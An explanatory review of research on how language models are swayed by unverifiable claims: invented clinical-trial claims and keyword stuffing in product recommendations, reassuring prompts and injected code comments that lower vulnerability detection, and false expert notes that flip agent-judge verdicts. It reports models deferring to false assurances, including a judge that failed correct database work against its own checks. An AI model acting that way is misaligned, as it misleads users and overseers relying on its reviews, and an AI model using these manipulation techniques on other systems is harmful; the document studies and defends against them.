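If a brand can beat CeraVe by adding one sentence about a clinical trial, every rival has a reason to add one. To test this, Chu and Hou again used lists of one real brand and nine invented ones, and gave the authority claim to none, some or all of the invented brands. The real brand always kept its neutral description. The third column shows the choices the real brand lost, divided equally among the rivals making the claim.

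| Rivals making the claim | Real brand's share | Average share of each rival with the claim | Share of each rival without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – | 0% |
| 1 | 19.8% | 80.2% | 0% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 15.0% | 0% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 4.1% | 0% |
| 9 | 93.8% | 0.7% | – |

When only one rival made the claim, it took most of the choices that had gone to the real brand. As more rivals made the claim, the models went back to choosing the real brand, but at different rates. With three rivals making it, Claude and Gemini chose the real brand 72% of the time, and GPT only 22%. With all nine, Claude chose the real brand 99% of the time, GPT 96% and Gemini 85%.

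Chu and Hou compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but all end up worse off if everyone does so than if no one does. The first condition fits well. A rival without the claim got nothing in any of the 1,414 trials where others had it, so making the claim always helped. But most of the advantage disappeared as more rivals made the claim, with their combined share falling from 80.2% with one claimant to 6.2% with nine.

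The second half fits less well, because each of the nine does slightly better when all of them make the claim (0.7%) than when none does (0%). It becomes a true dilemma only if the expense or risk of making the claim outweighs that gain. Inventing a trial takes almost no effort, but it could bring legal trouble, and an honest company would have to pay for a real trial. The real brand also had no chance to respond with claims of its own.

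*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) found a similar decline with honest changes, such as a clearer layout or a summary at the top. The first sellers to make them moved up the recommendations, but the average gain shrank towards zero as the rest of the ten sellers did the same. This is partly because one product can move up a ranking only if another moves down.

### Claims the model can't check

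Chu and Hou made up the clinical trial in their prompt, but nothing in the prompt showed that it was false, and the models couldn't look it up. If the trial were real, it would be a good reason to prefer the product. Star ratings and review counts are also just numbers in the prompt, and preferring the higher rating isn't usually called a bias. One could therefore say the experiment shows only that dishonest sellers can deceive a model, much as they can deceive a person.

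How much an unchecked claim should count depends on who is likely to make it. This can be written as a ratio:

P(claim | the product works better) / P(claim | it doesn't)

A seller's claim to have run a trial deserves a lot of weight if only sellers with a real trial make it, because the likelihood ratio is then high. The ratio is close to 1 if anyone can make the claim without penalty, and the claim should then count for almost nothing. Advertising law keeps the ratio above 1 in real shops by making false claims risky, so it is reasonable to give the trial some weight. Even Gemini's 99% doesn't prove that it gave the trial much weight, because a small reason can settle every choice between two products that are otherwise alike.

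Gemini's response to social proof is harder to defend. Chu and Hou's product listings gave every brand 5,000 reviews, so a claim to have thousands of positive ones added almost nothing. The only new information was an unsupported figure for how many users had seen an improvement, yet Gemini chose the unknown brand 81% of the time.

The competition results also fit poorly with this defence. If the models treated the trial as evidence of quality, they should have chosen any of the nine products that cited a trial over the one that didn't. Instead, they nearly always went back to choosing the known brand. That may be reasonable, since nine companies reporting the same trial result would look suspicious. Or the claim may have worked mainly by making one product stand out. To test which explanation is right, someone would have to give the rivals different, believable trials.

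Whichever explanation is right, the buyer can end up with a worse product. Chu and Hou distinguish between real evidence, vague phrases such as "clinically proven", and invented studies, and suggest that shopping platforms check such claims.

### Keyword stuffing and generative engine optimization

Generative engine optimization, or GEO, means rewriting a web page or product listing so that an AI system is more likely to use or recommend it. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues introduced the term in *GEO* (2023) and tested nine methods, including keyword stuffing. For each query, they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the top five Google results and had it write an answer with citations. They then rewrote one of the five pages and measured how its share of the answer changed.

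Their main measure counts the words in the sentences that cite a page and gives more weight to sentences near the start:

share = Σ |s| × e^(−pos(s)/|S|) / total words

Here |s| is the number of words in a sentence that cites the page, pos(s) is the sentence's position, and |S| is the number of sentences. The researchers then scaled the results so that the five pages' shares added up to 100%. For their second measure, "subjective impression", GPT-3.5 rated qualities such as relevance and how likely a user is to click the citation. They also ran a smaller test on Perplexity, a commercial AI search engine.

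| | Weighted share of words | Subjective impression |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, original page | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| With keyword stuffing | 17.7 | 20.2 |
| With added quotations | 27.2 | 24.7 |
| Perplexity, original page | 24.1 | 24.7 |
| With keyword stuffing | 21.9 | 28.1 |
| With added quotations | 29.1 | 32.1 |

Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that keyword stuffing offers little or no improvement. Their first measure supports this: stuffed pages lost 8% of their share with GPT-3.5 and 9% with Perplexity. But their second measure, which uses ratings from a language model, rose by 5% and 14% respectively. That model may give higher ratings to text that repeats the query, as some models did when they labelled search results. Adding quotations still raised the second measure more than keyword stuffing did.

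The pages in this test were already among Google's top five results for the query, so most of them probably contained its main words. Adding a quotation or a statistic gave the model something new to put in its answer, but adding more keywords did not.

In a test closer to shopping, Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025, *E-GEO*) had GPT-4.1 rewrite Amazon listings in fifteen styles. Five newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then ranked each rewritten listing against nine others for detailed requests adapted from Reddit posts. An advertising style moved a listing down by 1.2 to 2.3 places, depending on the model, and an authoritative tone moved it down by up to 1.4.

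These losses seem to conflict with the success of marketing claims in the other two studies. One likely reason is that Bagga and colleagues' shoppers described their needs in about 59 words on average, so a rewrite that replaced facts with slogans made the product look like a worse match. The ranking prompt also included an instruction to list products with misleading descriptions, which may have made the models more likely to penalize sales language.

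Next, Bagga and colleagues had GPT-4.1 repeatedly revise the rewriting instructions based on how the listings ranked. The instructions started from fifteen different styles but came to resemble one another, specifying factual, easily scanned text with plenty of words that buyers were likely to use. Keywords can therefore help when they describe features the product really has, such as "extra-wide slots" on a toaster. The gains were modest, at most about two-thirds of a place out of ten.

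A separate test covered 14 manipulative techniques. One was repeating category keywords, which is closer to old-fashioned keyword stuffing, and others included fake awards, invented statistics and hidden commands. The prompt told the models to rank manipulative listings lower. Across all 14 techniques, the more often the models flagged a listing as questionable, the worse it tended to rank. This is a general trend, so keyword stuffing may have done better or worse than the rest. GPT-5 and Claude flagged most of the attacks, while DeepSeek, Llama and Gemini missed more.

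Even honest rewriting often has little effect on rankings. Puerto and colleagues tested nine rewriting methods, not including keyword stuffing, on products, news and other web content. Only 3 of the 54 combinations of method and subject produced a significant improvement with GPT-4o-mini, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. For retail products, the best method moved an item up by 0.36 places on average, while putting the same item first in the model's input list moved it up by 2.77.

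In *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, Martinez (2026) rates the effect of keyword stuffing "null or negative". That judgment is fair for pages the model has already received. The experiments by Aggarwal, Bagga, Puerto and their colleagues all fixed the list of candidates in advance, so they don't show whether extra keywords could help a page get onto the list.

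### From test prompts to shopping assistants

Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, reports that more than 700 million weekly users have access to ChatGPT's shopping features and that 250 million customers have used Amazon's Rufus. These shopping assistants search for products before reading descriptions and choosing one, and they may also take account of the shopper's history, current stock and paid placement.

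Adding just the search step can completely change the result. Chu and Hou tested a simple version, in which a program showed the model only the products whose descriptions most closely matched the shopper's request. When the program gave the model five of the ten products and nobody made an authority claim, the real brand was never among them, so its share fell from 100% to 0%. When the program gave the model all ten, the real brand won every time again. The authority claim barely affected the search step, and nearly all of its effect came when the model chose.

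A rewrite can also help at one step and hurt at another. Martinez describes SAGEO Arena, a test that included searching 171,003 documents for candidates. Rewriting only the main text of a page to appeal to the model made the page about 9% less likely to appear in the top 20 search results and 6% less likely to be cited in the final answer.

A platform's ranking may therefore matter more than anything a seller writes. Affonso simulated a market with six sellers, a platform and an AI buyer that favoured products near the top of the list. When the platform ranked by quality, sellers' manipulative descriptions left consumers 9.6% better off, because better sellers earned more and could spend more on their descriptions. When the platform could also learn to sell prominent positions, consumers ended up 37.1% worse off. The simulation was a mathematical model that didn't include a language model,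 and Affonso chose the strength of each bias from earlier experiments, so it shows only what could happen in a market.

Direct tests of commercial systems are rarer, and most don't examine ordinary marketing language. Martinez cites one in which prompt injection raised the recommendation rate of an invented camera from 34.0% to 59.4%. In another, ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of products from 112 startups when given their names, but mentioned them in only 3.3% of general requests for a product of that kind. That fits a preference for known brands, although some of the startups may not have been the best answer.

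The evidence on visits and sales is weaker still. Martinez reviews a study by Watanabe and Nakayashiki in which a website changed some of its pages to suit AI assistants, and its visits from ChatGPT grew 5.7-fold. But visits to the pages it hadn't changed grew 3.5-fold over the same period, because more people were using ChatGPT. After adjusting for this, Watanabe and Nakayashiki estimated that the changes had multiplied visits by 1.82. A more cautious test, which compared this increase with how visits varied at other times, gave a p-value of 0.16, so the increase could be due to chance.

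## Security code review: telling the model that the code is safe

Software teams use language models to look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. Some programmers ask a model about a specific file, and others have one review every proposed change before merging it. Researchers can check these verdicts more easily than product recommendations, because many old vulnerabilities are public, along with their patches. They can give a model the same file before and after the patch, and it should flag only the unpatched version.

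The person asking a model to review code may say that the file looks fine, and a proposed change usually comes with a description, an author's name and the results of earlier scans. None of this changes what the code does. An attacker may get in if a reassuring remark makes the model miss a vulnerability, whereas a programmer loses some time if an alarming remark makes it flag safe code.

### Five ways of asking about the same file

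In *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review*, Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) gave six models 497 files from open-source projects, of which 247 contained a known vulnerability and 250 were patched versions. The vulnerabilities were common kinds, such as SQL injection, in which text that an attacker types into a form runs as a database command. The files were fairly hard to judge because the median file was 707 lines long and the median patch changed only five lines.

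Each model judged each file five times, with a different opening sentence each time. The neutral version asked for a review. Two versions suggested that the code was vulnerable, one tentatively and the other by naming the type of flaw and asking where it was. The other two suggested that the code was safe. The firmer of these said that an earlier review had found no flaw of that type, and ended with "Please confirm". The rest of the prompt stayed the same. A model that answered YES had to give a line number and quote the faulty code.

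GPT-4o-mini flagged 97.2% of the vulnerable files with the neutral prompt, but 3.6% when told firmly that the code was safe. Claude Opus 4.5's detection rate fell much less, from 95.7% to 88.8%. Among the four older models in the study, the drop ranged from 16 to 93 percentage points. Injection flaws were easier to hide this way than memory errors. In 34 cases all four older models missed the flaw, typically because the file lacked a protective check that could be mistaken for unnecessary overhead.

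Suggesting that the code was vulnerable had little effect on most of the models. They already flagged nearly everything without the suggestion, so the small effect doesn't show that they resisted it.

The firm version also combines a false claim with a request to agree. GPT-4o-mini may have answered NO because the user asked it to confirm the claim, which would be sycophancy, or because the claim changed its analysis of the code. A prompt with the same claim followed by an open question would help separate these explanations.

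### Sensitivity and criterion

A lower detection rate can mean that the model has become worse at telling vulnerable code from safe code, or that it has become less likely to flag code of either kind. Psychologists separate these with signal detection theory, which treats a judge as giving each item a suspicion score and flagging the items above some threshold.

The calculation needs two rates. H is the share of vulnerable files that the judge flags, and F is the share of patched files that it flags. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c) are then:

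d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A judge that flags vulnerable and patched files equally often has a d′ of 0. One that flags 69% of vulnerable files and 31% of patched ones has a d′ of about 1. The criterion, c, is negative when the judge tends to flag files and positive when it tends not to. A criterion shift is a change in c without a change in d′.

GPT-4o-mini flagged 96.8% of the patched files with the neutral prompt, almost the same share as for the vulnerable ones. Its sensitivity was therefore

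d′ = z(0.972) − z(0.968) ≈ 1.911 − 1.852 ≈ 0.06

The same calculation for both models and both prompts gives:

| | Vulnerable files flagged | Patched files flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, neutral prompt | 97.2% | 96.8% | 0.06 | −1.88 |
| GPT-4o-mini, told the code is safe | 3.6% | 2.0% | 0.26 | 1.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, neutral prompt | 95.7% | about 88% | 0.54 | −1.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, told the code is safe | 88.8% | about 71% | 0.66 | −0.89 |

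GPT-4o-mini had a detection rate of 97.2%, but it also flagged almost all the patched files. When told that the code was safe, it flagged almost nothing, which is not much use in a reviewer either. The rise in its d′ to 0.26 means little because it comes from nine vulnerable files and five patched ones. Opus could tell vulnerable files from patched ones somewhat better, and its criterion moved by about 0.6, compared with 3.8 for GPT-4o-mini.

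These figures probably understate Opus's accuracy, because some of the patched files contained other real flaws. Mitropoulos and colleagues examined 40 flagged patched files for each model and found that, on average, a quarter of the alerts identified real bugs that the projects later fixed. For Opus the share was 57.5%. If that share holds for all its alerts, Opus correctly flagged about 51 of every 100 patched files and wrongly flagged 37 of the other 49. Its false positive rate would be about 76% instead of 88%, and its d′ with the neutral prompt would be about 1.0. These are rough estimates based on 40 files and the assumption that the files Opus passed were clean.

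A model can also correctly answer YES on a vulnerable file but give the wrong reason. Opus identified the actual vulnerability in 54.0% of its detections with the neutral prompt and in 61.5% when told that the code was safe. Multiplied by the detection rates, these figures mean that Opus correctly explained the flaw in about 52% of all vulnerable files with the neutral prompt and 55% when told that the code was safe. By this stricter count, the assurance did not lower Opus's performance, and the detections it lost were mostly ones it had justified wrongly.

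### Authors, earlier scans and the cost of a mistake

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of cues on eight models. They used 435 pairs of vulnerable and patched C or C++ functions, plus 2,212 vulnerable functions in Java and Python. Every cue had a reassuring and an alarming version, and they tested two wordings of each.

The halo effect prompts attributed the code to either a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer. The anchoring prompts included a claim that an automated analysis had marked the code safe or vulnerable. The framing prompts came in two pairs. In the first pair, one prompt stated that recognising safe code avoids delays, and the other stated that missing vulnerable code can lead to a security breach. In the second pair, one prompt asked the model to verify that the code followed security guidelines,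 and the other asked it to identify violations of them.

Shahriar and colleagues measured susceptibility as the gap in detection rates between the two versions, divided by the detection rate with a neutral prompt. Susceptibility averaged 33.2% for framing, 23.5% for anchoring and 18.4% for the halo effect. These are relative figures, not percentage points. For example, LLaMA 3.3 detected 45.5% of the C and C++ vulnerabilities after the warning about breaches and 10.6% after the remark about delays. The gap of 35 percentage points is 67% of the model's neutral rate of 52.2%.

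Every model detected more vulnerabilities with the alarming framing than with the reassuring one. The code author's reputation had less consistent effects. GPT-5.2 found 94.0% of the vulnerabilities when told that the security engineer wrote the code and 89.6% when told that the junior developer did, so the more impressive title apparently made it slightly more likely to report a vulnerability. Claude Sonnet 4.6's verdict changed in the expected direction on 12 functions and in the opposite direction on 15. Shahriar and colleagues interpret this as two opposing halo effects that cancel out. But those 27 functions were only 6% of the total, and repeated runs showed no reliable effect in either direction, so the changes could be random variation.

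Across all combinations of model and cue, each extra point of detection came with 0.994 extra points of false positives. The table shows both rates for three models and the sentences about delays and breaches. Each cell gives the share of vulnerable functions flagged, then the share of patched functions flagged.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Reassuring | Alarming |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | 52.2%, 49.4% | 10.6%, 6.9% | 45.5%, 43.7% |
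| GPT-5.2 | 90.1%, 86.0% | 69.1%, 67.1% | 90.5%, 88.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1%, 63.5% | 53.5%, 48.6% | 67.1%, 67.3% |

Precision, the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable, therefore stayed almost flat, mostly between 49% and 55%. Random flagging would give 50% on this set. Shahriar and colleagues compare the cues to a volume knob that makes a model more or less likely to flag code but no better at recognising flaws.

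The problem with this conclusion is that the models could barely tell the two versions of a function apart to begin with. With the neutral prompt, d′ was about 0.07 for LLaMA 3.3, 0.21 for GPT-5.2 and 0.27 for Claude. A judge that can't distinguish the versions will flag both at about the same rate whatever the prompt contains, so precision was almost bound to stay flat. The same applies to GPT-4o-mini in the earlier experiment.

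A criterion shift may not always be a mistake. In signal detection theory, the best threshold depends on how much harm each type of error does, so a reviewer has some reason to flag less when told about delays from false alarms and more when told about breaches. As Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge, verifying compliance is also a different task from finding violations. But GPT-5.2's explanations in their data are harder to defend. The model flagged nine vulnerable functions only when told that the security engineer wrote them, and it correctly named the flaw in just two and reported something clearly wrong in five, such as a memory error that didn't exist. If the cue had led to a more careful reading, more of those explanations should have been right.

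The cues affected detection more for flaws that require following a program's logic than for those with a recognisable pattern. Changing the author shifted the detection rate by an average of 24.3 points for division by zero, but by 5.0 for "double free", in which a program releases the same piece of memory twice. Flaws that are hard to spot are probably close calls for the model, like choices between similar job applicants.

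### A judge with more ability to lose

Testing whether a cue damages sensitivity requires a judge that has some sensitivity to begin with. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) provides suitable data, although its judges assessed correctness instead of security. The study used 200 problems from beginners' programming contests in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The judges read the problem and the program and decided whether the program worked, with no reference solution and no way to run the code.

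Moon and colleagues then made six changes that left the program's behaviour the same. Four were short comments. One said "correct code", one credited an expert, one credited a beginner, and one described the wrong task. They also replaced the variable names with random letters and added functions that the program never used. The table averages GPT-4o's results for C++, Python, Java and JavaScript, and adds the d′ that follows from them:

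| Change | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 39.6% | 1.35 |
| "Correct code" | 92.6% | 51.2% | 1.42 |
| Written by an expert | 87.7% | 41.9% | 1.36 |
| Written by a beginner | 80.7% | 33.7% | 1.29 |
| Random variable names | 86.3% | 45.4% | 1.21 |
| Unused functions | 81.7% | 38.9% | 1.19 |
| Description of the wrong task | 61.4% | 22.8% | 1.04 |

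The comment "correct code" caused a clear criterion shift. GPT-4o accepted more of both the correct and incorrect programs, but could still tell them apart about as well as before. With the comment, it accepted more than half of the incorrect programs. Calling the author an expert had very little effect.

A comment describing the wrong task made GPT-4o reject more programs and lowered d′, a measure of its ability to distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones, from 1.35 to 1.04. Acceptance fell most for correct Java programs, from 86.5% to 59.8%. The lower d′ is plausible because the comment gives false information about what the code is for, whereas "correct code" gives no information about how the code works. So only some cues change the acceptance rate without also changing d′.

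Moon and colleagues also asked the judges to write test cases before giving a verdict, but the cues still affected the results. A judge can't learn how the program would behave just by writing a test, because it still has to work out the answer by reading the same code.

### Comments that did not hide a vulnerability

*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) found that comments falsely describing code as safe did not significantly reduce models' detection of vulnerabilities, even though two words can make GPT-4o accept an incorrect program. Thornton gave eight models 100 programs with one vulnerability each, once without comments and once with comments that falsely claimed that the code had passed a review or that another system handled the risk. Some of the comments also told the reviewer not to flag the problem, so the test included prompt injection as well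 as surface cues.

Claude Opus 4.6 detected 95% of the vulnerabilities without comments and 94% with them. GPT-5.2 went from 93.0% to 91.9%. Across all eight models, the change ranged from −4 to +5 percentage points, and none was statistically significant. More elaborate comments, tested on 30 of the programs, were no more effective. The three open-source models detected far fewer vulnerabilities without comments (53% to 72%), but the comments did not reliably affect them either.

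Part of the explanation may be who appears to be making the claim. In the first experiment by Mitropoulos and colleagues, the person who set the task said the code was safe. Thornton's comments were part of the code under review, and a reviewer has good reason to distrust what a program's own comments claim about it. A separate result from Mitropoulos and colleagues fits this explanation. They added standard claims of expertise or correctness to changes that reintroduced old vulnerabilities, and ran 264 tests on two commercial review tools. Only one change was approved because of such a claim, and the tool rejected it in all five repeat reviews. In another case, Claude Code wrote that security engineers "would not need to assert their credentials in code comments".

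Thornton's vulnerabilities were also probably easier to recognise than those in the other studies. They were in programs written for the test, and conventional scanning software could find all of them. By contrast, GPT-4o accepted 40% of the incorrect contest programs before Moon and colleagues added any comment, so many of its verdicts were already uncertain.

The null result has limits. Every program was vulnerable, so neither a false positive rate nor d′ can be calculated, and a reviewer that flagged everything would have scored 100% with or without comments. An automated scorer counted a vulnerability as detected if the model's response contained any of a list of keywords, such as the name of the flaw. A response that merely repeated a comment about SQL injection could therefore count as a detection. Thornton checked 14 responses to the elaborate comments and found one such case. Each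 model reviewed each version only once, so the test could easily have missed an effect of a few points.

Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* reports that the effect of reassuring comments in 100 malicious scripts depended on the type of model and on how much of the file the comments took up.

### Notes that the model can check

A reviewer can read a function to verify a claim that it checks whether a number is within range, unlike a claim that an expert wrote it. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) used claims that can be checked in this way to compare true and false claims about the same code. They wrote a program that analyses C and C++ functions and produces notes on which safety checks are present or missing for each risky operation, such as reading from a list at a given position.

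The false notes came in two forms. A false assurance was a claim that a vulnerable function already contained the missing check, citing a line where no such check existed. A false alarm was a claim that a patched function still lacked a check it had. The model could refute either by reading the function. Liu and Gao compared each false note with true notes about the same operations, so the difference between the two verdicts comes from the truth of the notes rather than their presence.

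They measured how far each type of false note moved verdicts in the direction of its own claim:

assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)

alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

With true notes, the model deepseek-chat detected 75% of the vulnerable functions. With false assurances it detected 64%, an assurance shift of about +0.11. It correctly cleared 67% of the patched functions with true notes and 79% with false alarms, so the false alarms made it flag fewer functions, an alarm shift of about −0.12. The asymmetry is roughly 0.23.

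Liu and Gao devised this measure after seeing results from four model configurations, then wrote down a prediction and tested it on seven new models. The asymmetry averaged +0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24) and was positive for six of the seven. False assurances significantly lowered detection in four of the new models, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations. Brown and colleagues found the reverse for false notes given to judges with tools.

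A uniform threshold shift doesn't explain this. If the notes only made a model more or less willing to flag code, a false alarm should have produced more flags, but on average it produced fewer. Both types of false note moved verdicts towards "safe", so the verdicts alone can't rule out that something about the false notes made the models more lenient, whatever the notes claimed.

The written answers suggest that the models checked the two claims differently. Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When a note wrongly described a check as missing, the model typically looked at the relevant line, found the check and called the note a false positive. The model more often repeated a false assurance without disputing it. Qwen-plus, however, disputed false assurances slightly more often than false alarms, and the false assurances barely affected its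 accuracy on this set of functions.

It may be easier to find a check that exists than to establish that one is missing. Liu and Gao tested this by asking deepseek-chat, in a separate request, to compare each claim with the code. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually recognise both when asked directly. False assurances were still somewhat harder to refute. Among 57 pairs of functions, it refuted every false assurance in 36 of the vulnerable versions and every false alarm in 48 of the patched ones.

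This partly fits Nickerson's definition of confirmation bias, because the model accepted a suggested conclusion without checking for evidence against it, but mainly when the suggestion was reassuring. It did check alarming suggestions, and usually found evidence against them.

### Withholding descriptions

The simplest defence is to leave out whatever the verdict shouldn't depend on. Mitropoulos and colleagues report that descriptions adapted to a reviewer's objections misled deployed review tools into approving changes that reintroduced known vulnerabilities. Withholding the description restored detection in 16 of the 32 cases. Withholding the commit message and code comments as well restored it in another 12. The tools had approved the other four changes even with a neutral description, so removing all three restored the baseline results.

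Telling the model to ignore the surrounding information is less reliable. Shahriar and colleagues measured the share of previously detected vulnerabilities that models missed when reassuring details accompanied the code. A detailed warning that those details might be misleading reduced the share from 45.5% to 5.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 33.1% to 8.9% for GPT-5.2. For LLaMA 4 it fell only from 92.9% to 88.5%, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it rose from 15.8% to 24.6%.

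A description may explain what a code change is supposed to do, so hiding it can deprive the model of useful information. Shahriar and colleagues suggest hiding the description while the model looks for vulnerabilities and restoring it when the model checks whether the code does what its author intended, but they haven't tested this. Hiding the author's name loses less, since the name has little to do with either task.

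Thornton advises against removing code comments, arguing that weaker models need the context. The main evidence is that DeepSeek Chat's detection rate fell from 93% to 89% when a program deleted the comments. But the deleted comments were the misleading ones, and the model also detected 89% on code that never had comments. In Thornton's own test, the difference between 93% and 89% was not significant (p = 0.22), so this is weak evidence that removing comments does harm.

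### Checking each claim separately

Some information is too useful to withhold from the models. Thornton got the best results by giving them the findings of conventional scanning software and asking them to verify each one. Detection reached 96.9%, and the models caught 27 of the 57 vulnerabilities they had previously missed. But this was close to a best case, because Thornton had already confirmed that such software could detect every vulnerability in the set. Liu and Gao found that true notes from their own program raised accuracy by only about 2 points, which could be chance.

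Liu and Gao looked for a way to keep true notes while reducing the damage from false ones. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions. On a new set, the rate rose only from 38% to 45%, which was not significant. Some of the original gain was probably luck, because they had picked the best of four ideas on the same functions they used to measure its success. Printing the cited line beside each note didn't help either, even when that line plainly contradicted the note.

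Checking the claims in a separate request worked better. The model first compares every claim with the code. In a second request, it receives the confirmed notes and a separate list of the claims that the code contradicts, then gives its verdict. Liu and Gao fixed this procedure in advance and tested it once on 300 new pairs. Deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances rose from 54% to 66% (p = 0.002), and its accuracy with true notes didn't change. In development tests, showing the refuted claims had helped more than deleting them.

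For qwen-plus, the gain was only 6 points, from 78% to 84%, and its detection rate with true notes fell by 5 points. Either change could be due to chance. The procedure also doubles the number of requests, and it only works for claims that can be checked against the code. Checking whether a security team approved a change would require access to the team's records.

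## Agents that grade other agents: a false note from an earlier reviewer

The models in most of the code review experiments could only read a program. A judge with tools can also run it, query a database or open a web page, so it should be able to check whether an earlier reviewer's note is right. Developers increasingly use such judges to grade AI agents, language models that carry out a task in many steps, such as reorganising files or fixing a bug. Brown and colleagues found that tools often don't protect a judge from a false note.

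The four judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and two open models, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. The agents' work came from five datasets. Three are from a collection called AJ-Bench and cover database tasks, file tasks and web research. The other two are Terminal-Bench 2.0, which contains command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, which contains bugs in real software. Every dataset has an automatic check for whether the agent succeeded, so the researchers knew the right verdict for each of about 980 pieces of work.

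Each judge graded the work first without a note and then with one that contradicted its first verdict. Each verdict was the majority of three runs. If the judge had passed the work, the note claimed that a domain expert had reviewed it and "determined with confidence" that the agent had not met some requirements. If the judge had failed the work, the note claimed that the expert had found all the requirements met. Brown and colleagues also instructed the judges to investigate before giving a verdict.

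### The 200-row database

In one task, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into an existing database table. When there was no note from an earlier reviewer, the judge counted the new rows, checked their ID numbers, confirmed that the right fields were blank and compared several records with the originals. Everything was correct, and the judge passed the work with 99% confidence.

In another run on the same work, the researchers told the judge that an expert had verified that the agent definitely did not succeed. The judge made much the same checks, found the same 200 correct rows and called the evidence clear. It then recounted the records to try to reconcile them with the expert's claim, and still found nothing wrong. In its final reasoning, it acknowledged that the database strongly indicated success, but added, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." It gave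 the work a failing grade with 70% confidence and listed the expert's claim as part of its evidence.

Deferring to an expert can be sensible, but this expert had named no faults, and the judge had already checked each requirement.

### How often the note changed a correct verdict

The table gives the harmful flip rate (the share of correct verdicts that the note turned wrong) for each judge and type of task.

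| Judge | Databases | Files | Web research | Command line | Bug fixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 48% | 40% | 36% | 39% | 37% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 10% | 27% | 18% | 3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 57% | 14% | 33% | 12% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48% | 29% | 6% | 14% | 36% |

Brown and colleagues summarise this as "up to 40%", which matches Opus's average over the five datasets. Some individual results are higher, but the highest, Qwen3's 77%, comes from only 47 database tasks. The bug-fixing rates are more precise because each is based on more than 350 correct verdicts.

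Without a note, the four judges were about equally accurate, and Opus was the best at 76.3%. When a false note contradicted every verdict Opus had got right, its accuracy fell to 47.0%, the lowest of the four. Sonnet's fell only from 74.7% to 66.8%, which made it the most accurate judge when false notes were present. A developer who chose a judge by its accuracy without a note would therefore have picked the one whose accuracy fell the most with a false one.

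Sonnet may have had an advantage on two of the datasets, because the command-line and bug-fixing agents ran on Sonnet 4.6. Brown and colleagues suggest that it may have been less likely to judge its own work wrong. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Sonnet also flipped less often than Opus on the other three datasets, where the work came from various models.

They also suggest that a note has less influence where the judge can settle the matter by running tests, as it can with bug fixes. Sonnet and Qwen3 fit this idea, since both were misled least often on bug fixes. But Opus was misled about as often on bug fixes as on web research, and GPT-OSS was misled six times as often.

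More investigation did not reliably help either. For the two Claude judges, runs with more steps were more likely to end in a harmful flip (correlations of 0.21 and 0.23), while for the open models they were less likely to (−0.27 and −0.12). The researchers observed the number of steps but did not control it. Difficult items probably take longer to investigate and are also easier to flip, so the Claude result doesn't show that more checking makes a judge worse.

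### What made a note effective

To find out which parts of the note mattered, Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet 138 pieces of failed work and a list of seven or nine possible types of error. Sonnet marked each type as present or absent, with and without a note claiming that they were present. The effect of a note is the share of the unmarked types that it persuaded the judge to mark:

effect = (marked with the note − marked without it) / (total types − marked without it)

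If the judge marks two of the seven types without the note and five with it, the note has added three of the five types that were left unmarked, an effect of 60%.

| What varied | Effect of each version |
|---|---|
| Statement or request | States that the errors are present: 65%. Tells the judge to treat them as present: 46%. Asks the judge to check for them: 22% to 24% |
| Source | Domain expert: 80%. Reviewer: 69%. No source: 62%. Automated checker: 54%. Earlier LLM judge: 38% |
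| Certainty | "Definitely": 62%. "Likely": 41%. "Appearing to": 35%. "Possibly": 22% |
| Placement | Standing instructions: 77%. User's message at the end: 66%. One message in the agent's record: 43%. Twenty-five such messages: 42% |

A note that confidently stated the errors as fact had far more effect on the judge than one that asked it to look into the same errors. A note with no source had more effect than one attributed to an automated checker or another language model, so naming a source that the judge gives less weight can apparently weaken a claim. Repeating the claim 25 times throughout the agent's record had no more effect than making it once.

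These percentages show how much the notes changed the judge's judgments, but not how much they hurt its accuracy. All the work had failed, so some of the extra errors Sonnet marked may have been real, and there was no answer key to check them against. This part of the study also covers only one judge.

Brown and colleagues also tested a much weaker note on simple pass or fail verdicts. Its writer admitted to only skimming the work but thought the agent might not have finished. Averaged over all combinations of judge and dataset, this note turned 11% of correct verdicts wrong, compared with 31% for the confident expert's note. Part of the 11% may be noise, since even a majority verdict from three runs can change on a rerun, but the confident note's effect is too large for noise to explain.

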